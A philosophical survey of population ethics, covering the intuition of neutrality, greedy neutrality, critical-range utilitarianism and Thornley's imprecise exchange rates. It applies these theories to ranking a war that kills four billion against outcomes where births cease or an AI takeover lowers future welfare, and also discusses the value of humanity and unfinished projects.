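Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it shapes ordinary practice so deeply that we seldom notice it. When a government makes the roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Economists who estimate the value of road safety leave these descendants out.

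Scarce resources do not explain the omission. New people use resources that others could have had, but so do people who are already alive, and we work hard to keep them alive.

The intuition doesn't hold at every level of welfare, meaning how good someone's whole life is for that person. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to add a person whose life would be full of suffering, and some think it is good to add a person whose life would be superb. Broome describes a neutral range between these extremes, where adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

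Broome proves that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good" here. We can write a world as a list of its people's welfare levels, with a dash for someone who never exists, and suppose that 4 and 5 are both in the neutral range.

1. If neutral means equally good, (2, 3, 4) is exactly as good as (2, 3, –).
2. For the same reason, (2, 3, 5) is exactly as good as (2, 3, –).
3. Two things that are exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so (2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5) are equally good.
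4. But (2, 3, 5) is better than (2, 3, 4), because it is better for the third person and the same for the other two.

So at most one level can be neutral in the sense of equality, and if a whole range of levels is neutral, none of them can be neutral in that sense. If (2, 3, 4) were exactly as good as (2, 3, –), then (2, 3, 5) would be better than (2, 3, –), and 5 would not be neutral. Likewise, if (2, 3, 5) were exactly as good as (2, 3, –), then (2, 3, 4) would be worse, and 4 would not be neutral. The worlds with and without an extra life in the range must therefore be unranked.

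This is the small-improvement argument again, where the improvement is one extra unit of welfare for the third person. It no longer relies on anyone's hesitation over a hard case, because anyone who accepts a neutral range has to accept that some worlds can't be ranked against each other.

Broome came to reject the range, largely because neutral additions are greedy, meaning that they can cancel gains and losses to other people. He also objects that nothing explains why the unranked pairs are unranked. In the standard examples, two different values conflict, as they did for Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for France. Adding a life to a world seems to involve only one kind of value, which the world then has more or less of.

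Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers by explaining value in terms of preference, so that one world is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. One person may favour adding people once their welfare passes 10, and another only once it passes 40, and Rabinowicz thinks both attitudes can be permissible. If so, nobody is required to prefer a world with an extra life at 25, or to prefer the world without it. He calls such worlds on a par, though unlike Chang he defines parity by permissible preferences. His answer is persuasive to a point, but it assumes that several thresholds are permissible. Broome instead holds that there is only one neutral level and that its location is vague.

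### Conditional reasons

Most people think we have a reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but no matching reason to create one who would be happy. This view is called the procreation asymmetry. It is puzzling because if a child's future misery counts against creating her, her future happiness ought to count in favour.

Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, traces the puzzle to the idea that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He thinks our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. Similarly, someone who makes a promise should keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to have some to keep. Creating a miserable child violates the requirement "if you create a person, give that person a good life", while having a happy child or no child satisfies it.

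Jacob Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores the view that a miserable life is worse for someone than never existing, but a happy life is not better for them. He explains this with conditional goods, which are worth having only if some condition holds. A drink is good for you if you are thirsty, but that does not make it good for you to become thirsty. If the good things in a happy life are conditional in this way, someone who never exists misses nothing by going without them. Nebel first uses conditional goods to explain a similar asymmetry in the value of early death, then extends the account to never existing.

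Conditional reasons have very different implications for the two versions of the loss outcome. If births cease, there will be no future people whom we could fail, so there is no loss of well-being to weigh against four billion deaths, though Frick thinks humanity's survival matters in other ways. If AI takes control and people keep having children, the requirement that those children's lives go well applies in full. Without the takeover, different children would probably have been born, so few of those born after it could say it had left them worse off. Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem, and Frick presents conditional reasons as a solution to both it and the asymmetry.

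Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier defences but criticise its central conditional principle. Applying the account to catastrophes raises a further difficulty, because a claim about what we have reason to do does not settle which outcome is better. Broome has given up neutrality as a claim about goodness but allows that it may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a happy child and yet do nothing wrong by not having one. Likewise, the end of births might be worse than the war even if nobody had a duty to create future generations.

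### Critical-range utilitarianism

To see how neutrality affects particular catastrophes, we need a rule that ranks worlds by people's welfare. The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare. It implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. A variation avoids this by subtracting a fixed number, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. If the critical level is 50, a life at 40 is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse by 10. Enough such lives would be worse than a population in torment, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion.

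Critical-range utilitarianism uses a range of critical levels. World X is at least as good as world Y if, for every critical level *c* in the range, the sum of (welfare − *c*) over everyone in X is at least as great as the same sum over everyone in Y. If neither world is at least as good as the other, they are unranked. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson published the formula in 1996.

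In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Elliott Thornley compares a world of one person at welfare 5 with a world of three different people, each at welfare 2. Each world's total is the sum of its people's welfare after subtracting the critical level, *c*, from each person's. If *c* is 0, the totals are 5 and 6, so the world of three is better. If *c* is 4, the totals are 1 and −6, so the world of one is better. If the critical range runs from 0 to 4, the two worlds are unranked.

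Now let the range run from 0 to 50. Suppose the war deprives each of its four billion victims of 40 units of welfare, or 160 billion units in all, and that a trillion people will live later if humanity keeps its future. The victims exist in both outcomes but live shorter lives in the war outcome, so *c* does not affect how bad their deaths are. It matters only for the later people, who exist in the war outcome but not in the loss outcome.

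If later lives have welfare 40, each contributes 40 when *c* is 0 and −10 when *c* is 50, so together they contribute between −10 trillion and +40 trillion. Once we subtract the 160 billion in value lost in the war, the war outcome is better than the loss outcome at some critical levels and worse at others, so the catastrophes are unranked. If later lives have welfare 60, they contribute between 10 trillion and 60 trillion. That exceeds the value lost in the war at every critical level, so the loss outcome is worse.

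| Later lives | Welfare of each | What they contribute | War outcome's total minus loss outcome's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 60 | 10 to 60 trillion | 9.84 to 59.84 trillion | Loss outcome worse |
| 1 trillion | 40 | −10 to 40 trillion | −10.16 to 39.84 trillion | Unranked |
| 1 trillion | −10 | −60 to −10 trillion | −60.16 to −10.16 trillion | War outcome worse |
| 10 billion | 60 | 100 to 600 billion | −60 to 440 billion | Unranked |
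| 1 billion | 60 | 10 to 60 billion | −150 to −100 billion | War outcome worse |

With a trillion later lives, the catastrophes cannot be ranked if the welfare of those lives is between 0.16 and 50.16. If the war killed nobody, the limits would be 0 and 50. Its four billion deaths shift each limit by only 0.16, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how good the future would have been.

These figures assume that births cease. Suppose instead that AI takes control and a trillion people are still born, but with welfare of 39 each rather than the 40 that people in a free future would have had. Both futures contain the same number of people, so the critical level *c* cancels out. The takeover reduces total welfare by a trillion units and the war reduces it by 160 billion, so the takeover is worse. Under this theory, a trillion missing lives cannot be ranked against the war's deaths, but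 making a trillion lives slightly worse is more than six times as bad as those deaths.

### How far up the range goes

On Narveson's slogan, we are neutral about making happy people, and this neutrality should hold however happy they would be. Rabinowicz calls this the radical interpretation. He prefers to work with a moderate one, on which neutrality holds only up to some good but not extraordinary level of wellbeing.

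If the range has no upper bound, the loss outcome in the worked case can never be worse than the war outcome, however good the future would have been. Even if every later life had welfare 1,000, some critical level would be higher, and at that level a trillion such lives would count heavily against the world. The loss outcome would not be better either, because at a critical level of 0 the trillion good lives easily outweigh the harm of the war. The theory therefore leaves the two outcomes unranked, so someone who shares Narveson's attitude cannot use it to show that the war is worse.

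A moderate range allows a sufficiently good future to outweigh the war, but the ranking can depend on exactly where the range stops. If it stops at 50, a trillion missing lives at welfare 60 make the loss outcome worse than the war. If it stops at 70, the same lives contribute −10 trillion at the highest critical level, so the two catastrophes are unranked. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between 50 and 70.

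Many people also find it odd that a life at 40 can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. Rabinowicz has suggested removing the oddity by redefining the range, so that lives within it are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. Any life that is good for the person who lives it would improve the world. We would then have to ask whether later people would have lives worth living, by a standard that many ordinary lives might not meet. Rabinowicz first hoped that this change would also make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, because a wide range of neutral lives would separate lives worth living from lives worth not living. By 2020 he had changed his mind, having found that a truly repugnant version of the conclusion can return once some lives are unranked against each other.

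### Thornley's objections and his alternative

Thornley agrees that some populations are unranked but thinks that critical-range views are wrong about where the incomparability arises. One objection is that if the range ends at 50, no number of lives at 49, even a trillion, would be better than a single life at 51. This is because at the highest critical level, the single life contributes 1 and each of the others contributes −1.

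A defender might reply that something important could happen at that level. Thornley therefore describes lives that contain a short dreamless sleep, some period of happiness and nothing else. If a life with one second of happiness is in the neutral range and a life with two seconds is just above it, then no number of one-second lives is better than one two-second life, even if the one-second lives together contain billions of years of happiness and no suffering. Wherever the range lies, a jump of this kind must occur among lives that contain only happiness or lives that contain only suffering.

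The theory also ranks too many things, because it represents each life by a single number and so has to rank any two lives and any two populations of the same size. Thornley compares a turbulent life of great highs and lows with a drab one of muzak and potatoes. Neither need be better, and adding ketchup to the drab life need not make it better than the turbulent one. The same problem arises with the takeover that lowers a trillion lives from 40 to 39. Real lives under AI rule might be safer and less free, and perhaps no single number can capture that change.

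Thornley's own proposal, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, starts from trade-offs within a life. A child who must eat five Brussels sprouts to get a bowl of jelly may find the trade neither worth it nor not worth it, and may feel the same about eating four. Thornley concludes that the exchange rate between good and bad things is imprecise. In the simplest version, each life contains quantities of happiness and suffering. Happiness can have any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights of happiness and suffering sum to 1. A life's value at a given weight is its weighted happiness minus its weighted suffering. One population is at least as good as another if its total value is at least as great at every weight in that range.

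Suppose one life has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another has 10 and 6. If happiness has weight 0.4 and suffering 0.6, the lives' values are 1 and 0.4. If the weights are swapped, the values are 2 and 3.6. The lives are unranked because the two weightings order them differently. Thornley thinks they should be unranked, because it is unclear whether the second life's extra happiness is worth its extra suffering.

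Suppose that each victim of the war loses years that would have contained 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. The four billion deaths then remove between 8 billion and 16 billion units of value, depending on the weight. If a trillion later people would each have had 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering, their lives would contribute between −1.8 trillion and +1.8 trillion, so the war and loss outcomes are unranked. If they would each have had 9 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, their lives would contribute between 3 trillion and 5 trillion, and the loss outcome is worse. On this view, it makes no difference that the missing people never exist, and a missing life is hard to compare with a death only when the life would have contained roughly equal amounts of good and bad.

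The view also limits greediness, because a blank life, with nothing good or bad in it, counts for nothing, and only lives that contain something bad can cancel a good. One of the two drawbacks Thornley admits is that some good lives cannot be ranked against neutral ones. For example, a life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is neither better nor worse than a life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering.

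The other drawback is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Any life with a little happiness and no suffering makes the world better, so enough of them can outweigh anything. With the figures above, a trillion lives with a tenth of a unit of happiness each would contribute at least 40 billion units, well over the loss from the four billion deaths. Thornley replies that we wrongly picture such lives as years of boredom, which is itself a kind of suffering, and should instead imagine a long dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure at the end. That makes it easier to call the lives good, but many people will still refuse to accept that a trillion such lives could outweigh the deaths of half the people alive.

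## How extra future lives can cancel the badness of present deaths

Broome argues that even if adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, extra lives can cancel the badness of other people's deaths. He calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If he is right, we can't safely ignore added people when we judge a disaster that kills people who already exist. This affects how we judge almost any catastrophe, because almost any catastrophe changes how many people will ever live.

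### Adam, Eve and Cain

Rabinowicz sets out the problem with four outcomes. Adam and Eve exist in all of them, and Cain exists in only two.

| Outcome | Adam's welfare | Eve's welfare | Cain's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | – |

Suppose 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range. We also need to judge that C is better than B. The same three people exist in both, and moving from B to C takes one unit from Eve, gives Cain two and makes everyone equally well off. The next step is to compare A with C.

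1. B is not worse than A, because it only adds Cain at a neutral level.
2. C is better than B.
3. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, by transitivity. Step 1 rules that out.
4. So A is not better than C.

Eve has 4 in A and only 3 in C, so Cain's existence cancels her loss. A similar argument about B and D shows that an added life can also cancel a gain.

1. C is not better than D, because it only adds Cain at a neutral level.
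2. C is better than B.
3. If B were better than D, C would be better than D too. Step 1 rules that out.
4. So B is not better than D.

But Eve is better off in B than in D, Adam is no worse off, and Cain has a life worth living.

We can check the first result with critical-range utilitarianism. At a critical level of 1, A totals 5 and C totals 6. At a critical level of 3, A totals 1 and C totals 0. Their order changes within the range, so the theory does not rank A against C.

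With more added people, the losses can be much larger. In another example from Rabinowicz, Adam falls from 30 to 3, Eve falls from 40 to 3, and a hundred new people join them at 3. The worlds before and after are again unranked. Rabinowicz admits that the argument is weaker here. It requires a hundred gains of two units each to outweigh losses of 27 and 37, and some will deny that many small gains can outweigh a few very large losses.

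### Two meanings of "neutral"

Broome objects that a bad thing plus a neutral thing should add up to a bad thing. Rabinowicz replies that this confuses two ideas. A neutral change makes the world neither better nor worse, while a *strongly* neutral change also never affects the verdict on whatever else happens alongside it. Only strong neutrality rules out greediness, and Rabinowicz never claimed that extra lives are strongly neutral.

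They could not be strongly neutral at both levels 1 and 3. If they were, Eve's loss would make C worse than A, whether or not Cain existed. C is better than B, so A would also be better than B. But B differs from A only by adding Cain at level 1, which was supposed to be neutral.

So Rabinowicz can accept greediness without contradiction, but the intuition then loses much of its practical use. Economists who leave descendants out of their estimates of road safety need strong neutrality, because they assume that these descendants cannot affect the verdict.

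### Broome's conclusion about climate change

In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome applies the problem to climate change. He cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that climate change will be killing around seven million people a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario, or about 1.5 million with moderately strenuous efforts to slow it.

Climate change will also affect who is born. People who die young have no more children, and rising seas will force millions to migrate. Broome expects a large change in the total number of people who ever live, but he does not predict whether that number will rise or fall. He knows of no mechanism that returns a population to its earlier path, so a few extra people now will mean some extra people in every later generation.

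If those changes are neutral but greedy, they will probably cancel the badness of the deaths. Broome therefore concludes that anyone who accepts a neutral range must call global warming "probably not bad, but neutral", which he finds absurd.

The word "probably" is needed because the result depends on the figures. Suppose that warming kills 50 million people who each lose 40 units of welfare, or two billion units in all. Suppose it also leads to 500 million extra births, each with a welfare of 40. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 50, the extra people contribute between −5 billion and +20 billion units, so the worlds with and without warming are unranked. They are also unranked if warming prevents 500 million such births. We could be sure that warming was bad in both cases only if the whole neutral range lay between 36 and 44. But if warming changed the population by only ten million, it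 would be bad at every critical level from 0 to 50.

Rabinowicz doubts that the conclusion counts against him more than against Broome. On Broome's own view, with its single vague neutral level, the same figures would make it indeterminate whether warming was bad. Broome admits that, without neutrality, we have no right to assume that climate change is bad just because it will kill millions of people, since its effect on population might be good enough to outweigh the deaths. Giving less weight to welfare the later it comes would shrink the effects on distant generations, but Broome rejects this because it would make the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars worse than the millions in the Second World War. The climate case is therefore a weak reason to prefer a vague neutral level to a neutral range, though it is a much better reason to stop ignoring population.

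### Setiya's objection to longtermism

Longtermists believe we have very strong moral reasons to protect the far future. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Kieran Setiya explains the arithmetic behind this view. If humanity lasts another million years with a tenth of its present population, eight trillion people are still to come. Lowering the probability of early extinction by one in a million then saves eight million lives in expectation, so it counts for more than saving a million people today.

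Setiya objects that the calculation treats extra happy lives as an improvement. If neutrality is right, he writes, "the extra lives don't make the world a better place, all by themselves", and small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else. In another passage, quoted in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022), Setiya returns to Parfit's three outcomes and says that many people would see a bigger gap between peace and the 99% war than between that war and one that kills everyone. Longtermists disagree, he says, because they count the trillions of people who would otherwise have been born.

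Setiya's objection succeeds only if the missing people do not count in the calculation, which requires strong neutrality. If neutrality is greedy, they still affect the result. A longtermist can then no longer show that preventing extinction is better than saving the million, but Setiya cannot show that it is worse.

### Populations of equal size

Katie Steele develops this reply in *Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives*, which appeared in Campbell and Torpman's collection and later in the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*. She first points out that Setiya's list of threats includes "value lock-in", such as a lasting tyranny, which might lower the quality of future lives without reducing their number. Being neutral about extra lives is no reason to care less about this threat.

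MacAskill had suggested that neutrality causes problems even here. In his example, Alice will be born in 2070 if governments keep subsidizing fossil fuels. If they end the subsidies, Bob will be born instead and will be happier than Alice would have been. MacAskill argues that if neutrality is true, preventing Alice's existence and creating Bob are each neutral, so doing both is neutral and we have no reason to prefer Bob's existence.

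The argument works only if two neutral changes are always neutral when combined, and Broome's proof about the neutral range shows that they need not be. A world with Bob can be better than a world with Alice even though neither is ranked against a world without either child, and critical-range utilitarianism gives this result.

Neutrality is compatible with this ranking but does not require it. Steele notes that defenders of neutrality usually accept what Parfit called the No-Difference View, on which the fact that Bob and Alice are different people does not affect the comparison.

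### Steele's extension to very large numbers

Extinction changes the number of people. Steele makes three assumptions to see what neutrality implies in that case. First, the neutral range runs from zero to infinity, so adding a person with any life worth living is neutral. Second, if two populations are the same size, the one with higher average welfare is better. Third, "better than" is transitive. She calls the choice of average welfare arbitrary and expects similar rules to give similar results.

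She then describes a way to cancel losses. Adding a large number of lives barely worth living to the people who will exist anyway gives a population that is unranked against the original. If the added people are then made better off at the expense of the original people, and gain more in total than the original people lose, average welfare rises, which makes the new population better than the one with the barely good lives. It therefore cannot be worse than the original population.

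Suppose each of the four billion victims in the war outcome loses 40 units of welfare, so the original people lose 160 billion units in total. A trillion added people can cancel that loss if each has a welfare of just over 0.16. With 100 trillion added people, just over 0.0016 each is enough.

Anyone who denies that tiny gains to many people can outweigh deaths will reject the average rule and therefore these figures. But if the future would be good, this objection does not rule out extra lives outweighing the deaths, because the gains would not be tiny. If each added person has a welfare of 40, each is 40 units above a life barely worth living, which is as much as each victim loses by dying, and there are many more added people than victims.

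The reverse argument uses extra lives to cancel gains to existing people, even when the change looks like an improvement for everyone. Suppose a policy gives existing people 160 billion extra units and also leads to a trillion extra lives at 60. Now imagine a world where existing people gain nothing and the trillion extra people live at 61. Neutrality implies that this world is no better than the original. But it is better than the policy's result, because the extra people have a trillion more units in total, which outweighs the 160 billion fewer for existing people. So the policy's result is no better than the original world either.

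Steele seems to be mistaken in saying that this breaks Arrhenius's Dominance Addition principle. As she words it, the principle is only that adding good lives and benefiting everyone else does not make things *worse*. By her own first recipe, the policy's result isn't worse than the original world. The two are unranked, which is strange but doesn't violate the principle.

The second recipe also depends on how good a life can be. Steele concludes that any number of added lives can cancel any gain, but for a single added child to cancel 160 billion units, the child's welfare would have to exceed 160 billion. If there is a maximum to how good a human life can be, a few added people can cancel only modest gains, though a trillion can still cancel enormous ones.

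Steele uses a table to show what this means for someone deciding how to spend a fixed sum. The short-sighted option helps a fixed number of people who will exist whatever happens. The far-sighted option tries to prevent extinction, and it succeeds only in State 1, which is very unlikely.

| Option | State 1: people who will exist anyway | State 1: additional people | State 2: people who will exist anyway | State 2: additional people |
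|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Modest gain | None | Modest gain | None |
| Far-sighted | None | Extreme gain | None | None |

On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the far-sighted option is better if the extreme gain is large enough to make up for the low probability of State 1. On the neutral view, the two options may be unranked. If so, considerations of welfare neither require nor forbid sacrificing present people for future ones.

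A defender of neutrality could reply that the far-sighted option is worse in State 2 and not better in State 1, so we should not choose it. Whether that is right depends on how to combine unranked outcomes with probabilities, which neutrality alone does not settle.

Steele thinks longtermists' critics should ask whether real choices look like her table, though she is not defending longtermists' spending plans. She offers another version of the table with a medium-sighted option, such as building good institutions. In every state, this option would greatly help the people who will exist anyway and also lead to a few more people. The far-sighted option might backfire and make a lasting tyranny more likely, so even someone who accepts the total view might have no reason to choose it.

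### Peace, the 99% war and extinction

Steele's verdict on Parfit's three outcomes gives Setiya only part of what he wants. She assumes that as many people will eventually live after the 99% war as after peace, so peace is better. The two wars are unranked because only the 99% war leaves survivors who can have descendants, so the gap between the wars is not much greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war.

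But peace and extinction may also be unranked. Compared with the 100% war, peace saves eight billion lives and adds a vast number of people who live well. The added people can cancel the benefit to those saved. Very few people drawn to neutrality will want to say that peace is no better than a war that kills everyone. Setiya says most of us agree that the 99% war is better than extinction, and neutrality without an upper limit does not support that judgment either.

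One remedy is to put a ceiling on the neutral range, as the moderate interpretation does. Suppose each person killed loses 40 units of welfare, and a trillion people with a welfare of 40 will live later unless everyone dies. The table shows how the verdicts change as the ceiling is lowered, with the bottom of the range fixed at zero.

| Ceiling of the neutral range | 99% war compared with 100% war | Peace compared with 100% war |
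|---|---|---|
| None | Unranked | Unranked |
| 50 | Unranked | Unranked |
| 40.2 | Unranked | Peace is better |
| 10 | 99% war is better | Peace is better |
| 0 (the total view) | 99% war is better | Peace is better |

For peace to be better than extinction but the two wars to be unranked, the ceiling must be between about 40.003 and 40.32. This range is narrow because the future population is so large. If only ten billion people were still to come, any ceiling between about 40.3 and 72 would meet both conditions.

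With a ceiling of 10, the 100% war is worse than the 99% war by at least 30 trillion units, while the 99% war is worse than peace by about 317 billion. Parfit's judgment about the two gaps then holds, and Setiya's objection to longtermism no longer applies. Steele makes the general point that lowering the ceiling reduces the difference between neutrality and the total view. Thornley observes in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that critical-range views behave more like the total view as the range moves closer to zero.

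### Rankings that depend on the options available

Steele reports that Frick, like Rabinowicz, thinks defenders of neutrality can accept some greediness. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) discusses Broome's objection while exploring a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on the number of happy lives. In later work, Frick also allows the comparison between two outcomes to change when a third becomes available. If A and B are the only options, there may be nothing wrong with choosing B, where Cain has a welfare of 1. But if C is also available, choosing B leaves Cain worse off than the others for no good reason. The argument that A is not better than C relies on a comparison between A and B, which on Frick's view may no longer hold once C is an option.

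Steele thinks this might make neutrality less greedy. But she says that Teruji Thomas has worked out theories of this kind in detail, and in them additional people's lives still affect which option is better. If she is right, these theories do not support Setiya's conclusion that we can leave those lives out.

Melinda Roberts, in the same collection as Steele, defends a different version that ranks all the outcomes in the cases she discusses. On her view, one outcome is worse than another only if someone who exists in the worse outcome would have been better off in some available outcome. When C is available, B can be worse than A because Cain could have had 3 instead of 1, and C can be worse than A because Eve could have had 4. The argument for greediness then fails at its first step.

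A drawback of Roberts's view is that it gives up the usual ranking of populations of equal size. Suppose the only options are to create one person at 90 or a different person at 50, and neither could have been better off. Roberts says the outcomes are equally good. By the same reasoning, a future under permanent AI rule could be as good as a free one, provided its inhabitants had decent lives, would not have existed without the takeover and could not have been better off. Roberts replies that real cases are rarely like this, because somebody could usually have done more for the people who come to exist. She gives climate change as an example, and an AI takeover would probably be another.

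## Whether civilization and humanity have a value that a count of lives misses

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives a possible reason to fear extinction besides lost welfare. Some people care most about what Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They too could find a war that kills everyone far worse than one that kills 99% of people, because they could expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

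If such goods matter in their own right, they suggest a direct argument that some catastrophes are unranked.

1. Deaths harm the people who die, the collapse of civilization also destroys institutions, knowledge and cultures, and extinction ends humanity itself.
2. Institutions, knowledge, cultures and humanity have value beyond what they add to anyone's welfare.
3. So these losses differ in kind.
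4. Losses that differ in kind cannot be ranked against each other.
5. So the war outcome and the loss outcome are unranked.

The argument would answer Broome's complaint that nothing explains the unranked pairs in the neutral range, because here several kinds of value conflict.

### Keeping what is valuable

Frick defends the second premise for humanity. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.

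1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.
2. The right response to this kind of value includes caring that the valuable thing survives.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure humanity's survival, even if extra happy lives do not make the world better.

The second step needs a restriction, because someone can value a concert properly without wanting it to go on forever. Frick suggests that we savor passing things but cherish things that can last, such as species and languages. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that this explains why many people want humanity to last for ages, but few want as many people as possible to be alive at any one time.

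G. A. Cohen held a similar view about valuable things in general, arguing that we should value them as the particular things they are and not merely for the amount of value they contain. If he is right, we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when destroying it would make room for something better. Jacob Nebel has argued that this sort of conservative bias may make some cases of status quo bias rational.

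Conservatism does not clearly favor humanity's future over the people alive now. The war kills four billion people, each an existing and irreplaceable thing of value, and destroys cities, libraries and perhaps whole languages. A conservative has reasons to oppose both catastrophes and still has to weigh them against each other. Cohen thought his conservatism was incompatible with always bringing about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that we can rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last in them. Refusing to treat valuable things as replaceable is therefore compatible with a complete ranking.

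Mogensen also finds a difficulty for anyone who believes both that humanity has final value and that adding extra lives is neutral. If neutrality is greedy, the lives that come with humanity's survival can cancel the value of that survival. In the earlier case with a trillion later people at welfare 40, the war outcome's total was 10.16 trillion units lower than the loss outcome's at the highest critical level. For the war outcome to be better at every critical level, humanity's survival would have to be worth more than those 10.16 trillion units, which equal the loss from 254 billion deaths at 40 units each. If the neutral range has no upper limit, no finite value is enough.

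Humanity may also be a poor candidate for conservation. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen adds that people are now driving other species extinct at rates at least as high as those in earlier mass extinctions, which anyone who wants to conserve species has good reason to deplore. Someone can share these doubts about how much humanity's survival is worth and still think it has some value that a sum of welfare leaves out.

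### Finishing what people have started

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes long-term projects that are not yet finished. Knutzen (2023) develops this remark into an argument in *Unfinished Business*.

1. Humanity has begun valuable projects that aim at a goal, such as the scientific attempt to understand nature.
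2. Progress towards such a goal is valuable apart from any welfare it produces.
3. Extinction any time soon would end that progress.
4. So extinction would be bad in a way that a count of welfare misses.

Knutzen separates the value of continuing something from the value of completing it. He assumes that art has no overall goal, so we can ask whether it would be good for people to keep making art, but not whether it would be good for them to finish. Science does have a goal, even if people never fully reach it.

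Knutzen argues that the value of completion is separate from welfare. If later people discovered a single theory of all physical forces, or found out how common intelligent life is in the universe, he thinks their discoveries would make humanity's history more meaningful even if they were no better off. He also compares a long future of little cultural development with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. If average welfare is the same in both, the longer future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one is more meaningful. He thinks people could reasonably trade welfare against meaning, though he does not say at what rate.

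A welfarist, who thinks that only welfare matters, will object that scientific progress is pointless if it benefits no one. It is then like people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, when nobody will ever see it and nobody enjoys taking part. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having, and that the objection assumes the welfarism he rejects.

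Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our meaning-based reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen describes. Susan Wolf's influential account of meaning in life, for example, counts ongoing activities as well as tasks with a goal. If the same holds for humanity, centuries of art and friendship would add meaning even if they completed no task.

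The value Knutzen describes has a limit, since a project can contribute no more once it is complete. If humanity had finished all its projects, its extinction would no longer be bad in this respect. Knutzen accepts this because he offers unfinished business as only one of several reasons to prevent extinction. The limit matters for comparisons with the war, because a trillion more people would not make understanding nature a trillion times as valuable. Similarly, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener allows that the flourishing of the human species may be good in itself, but says that our concern for the far future becomes less overwhelming the less it depends on the number of future people.

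Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard defend another argument in Campbell and Torpman's collection. They think that preventing extinction makes the sacrifices of earlier generations more worthwhile, and that we wrong those generations if we squander what they gave up. This may be a reason to keep humanity going, but it concerns what we owe to the dead, not how bad extinction would be.

Valuing achievement does not always favor a longer history. Perfectionists value excellence in fields such as art, science and politics for its own sake. Mogensen thinks it is more plausible to average this value across people than to add it up, much as mediocre late films can spoil a great director's career. On that view, a history that ended at its height could be better than one that continued in comfort but produced nothing remarkable.

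### What the living lose when they have no successors

Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to old age but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which nobody dies early but people have become infertile, which is the version of the loss outcome where births cease. He expects that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless.

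He argues from this prediction that our ability to value things depends more on the survival of other people after us than on our own survival. We know that we will die, and we still find our activities worthwhile, but many of them would seem much less so if we learned that humanity was about to disappear. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes humanity's disappearance as "a far greater threat" than our own deaths to our ability to lead lives with value in them.

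The prediction could be wrong, or could hold only when the end is close. People who learn that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable rarely give up their work. But if Scheffler is even partly right, the loss outcome harms people now alive, even though it kills none of them. In the earlier figures, the war's victims lose 160 billion units of welfare. If the end of births took 20 units from each of the eight billion people alive, their total loss would be the same, without counting future lives or any value humanity itself has.

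This part of Scheffler's argument makes the two catastrophes easier to compare, because in both the harm is a loss of welfare to existing people. He also thinks we have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on our attachments. Only those reasons support the claim that extinction is a different kind of loss.

### Collapse followed by recovery

In the war outcome, humanity survives and civilization can recover, but some things may be lost permanently. Whether we should count that damage with the deaths or with the loss of potential depends on why civilization matters.

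| What has value | Collapse, then recovery | Births cease | AI takes control and births continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity itself | Survives | Lost | Survives, though perhaps without flourishing |
| Unfinished projects | Delayed | Left unfinished | AI may finish them |
| Successors who carry on what we value | Fewer, but still there | None | Present, but perhaps unable to carry it on |
| Existing cultures, buildings and institutions | Many gone for good | Fall out of use | May survive |

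The hunger and disorder that survivors suffer belong with the deaths, because they are also harms to people. A delay in science counts as lost potential, but only a tiny part of it if people catch up after a century. The loss of a language fits neither category. A recovered civilization would have its own languages, but Cohen's conservative does not think a replacement makes up for the original.

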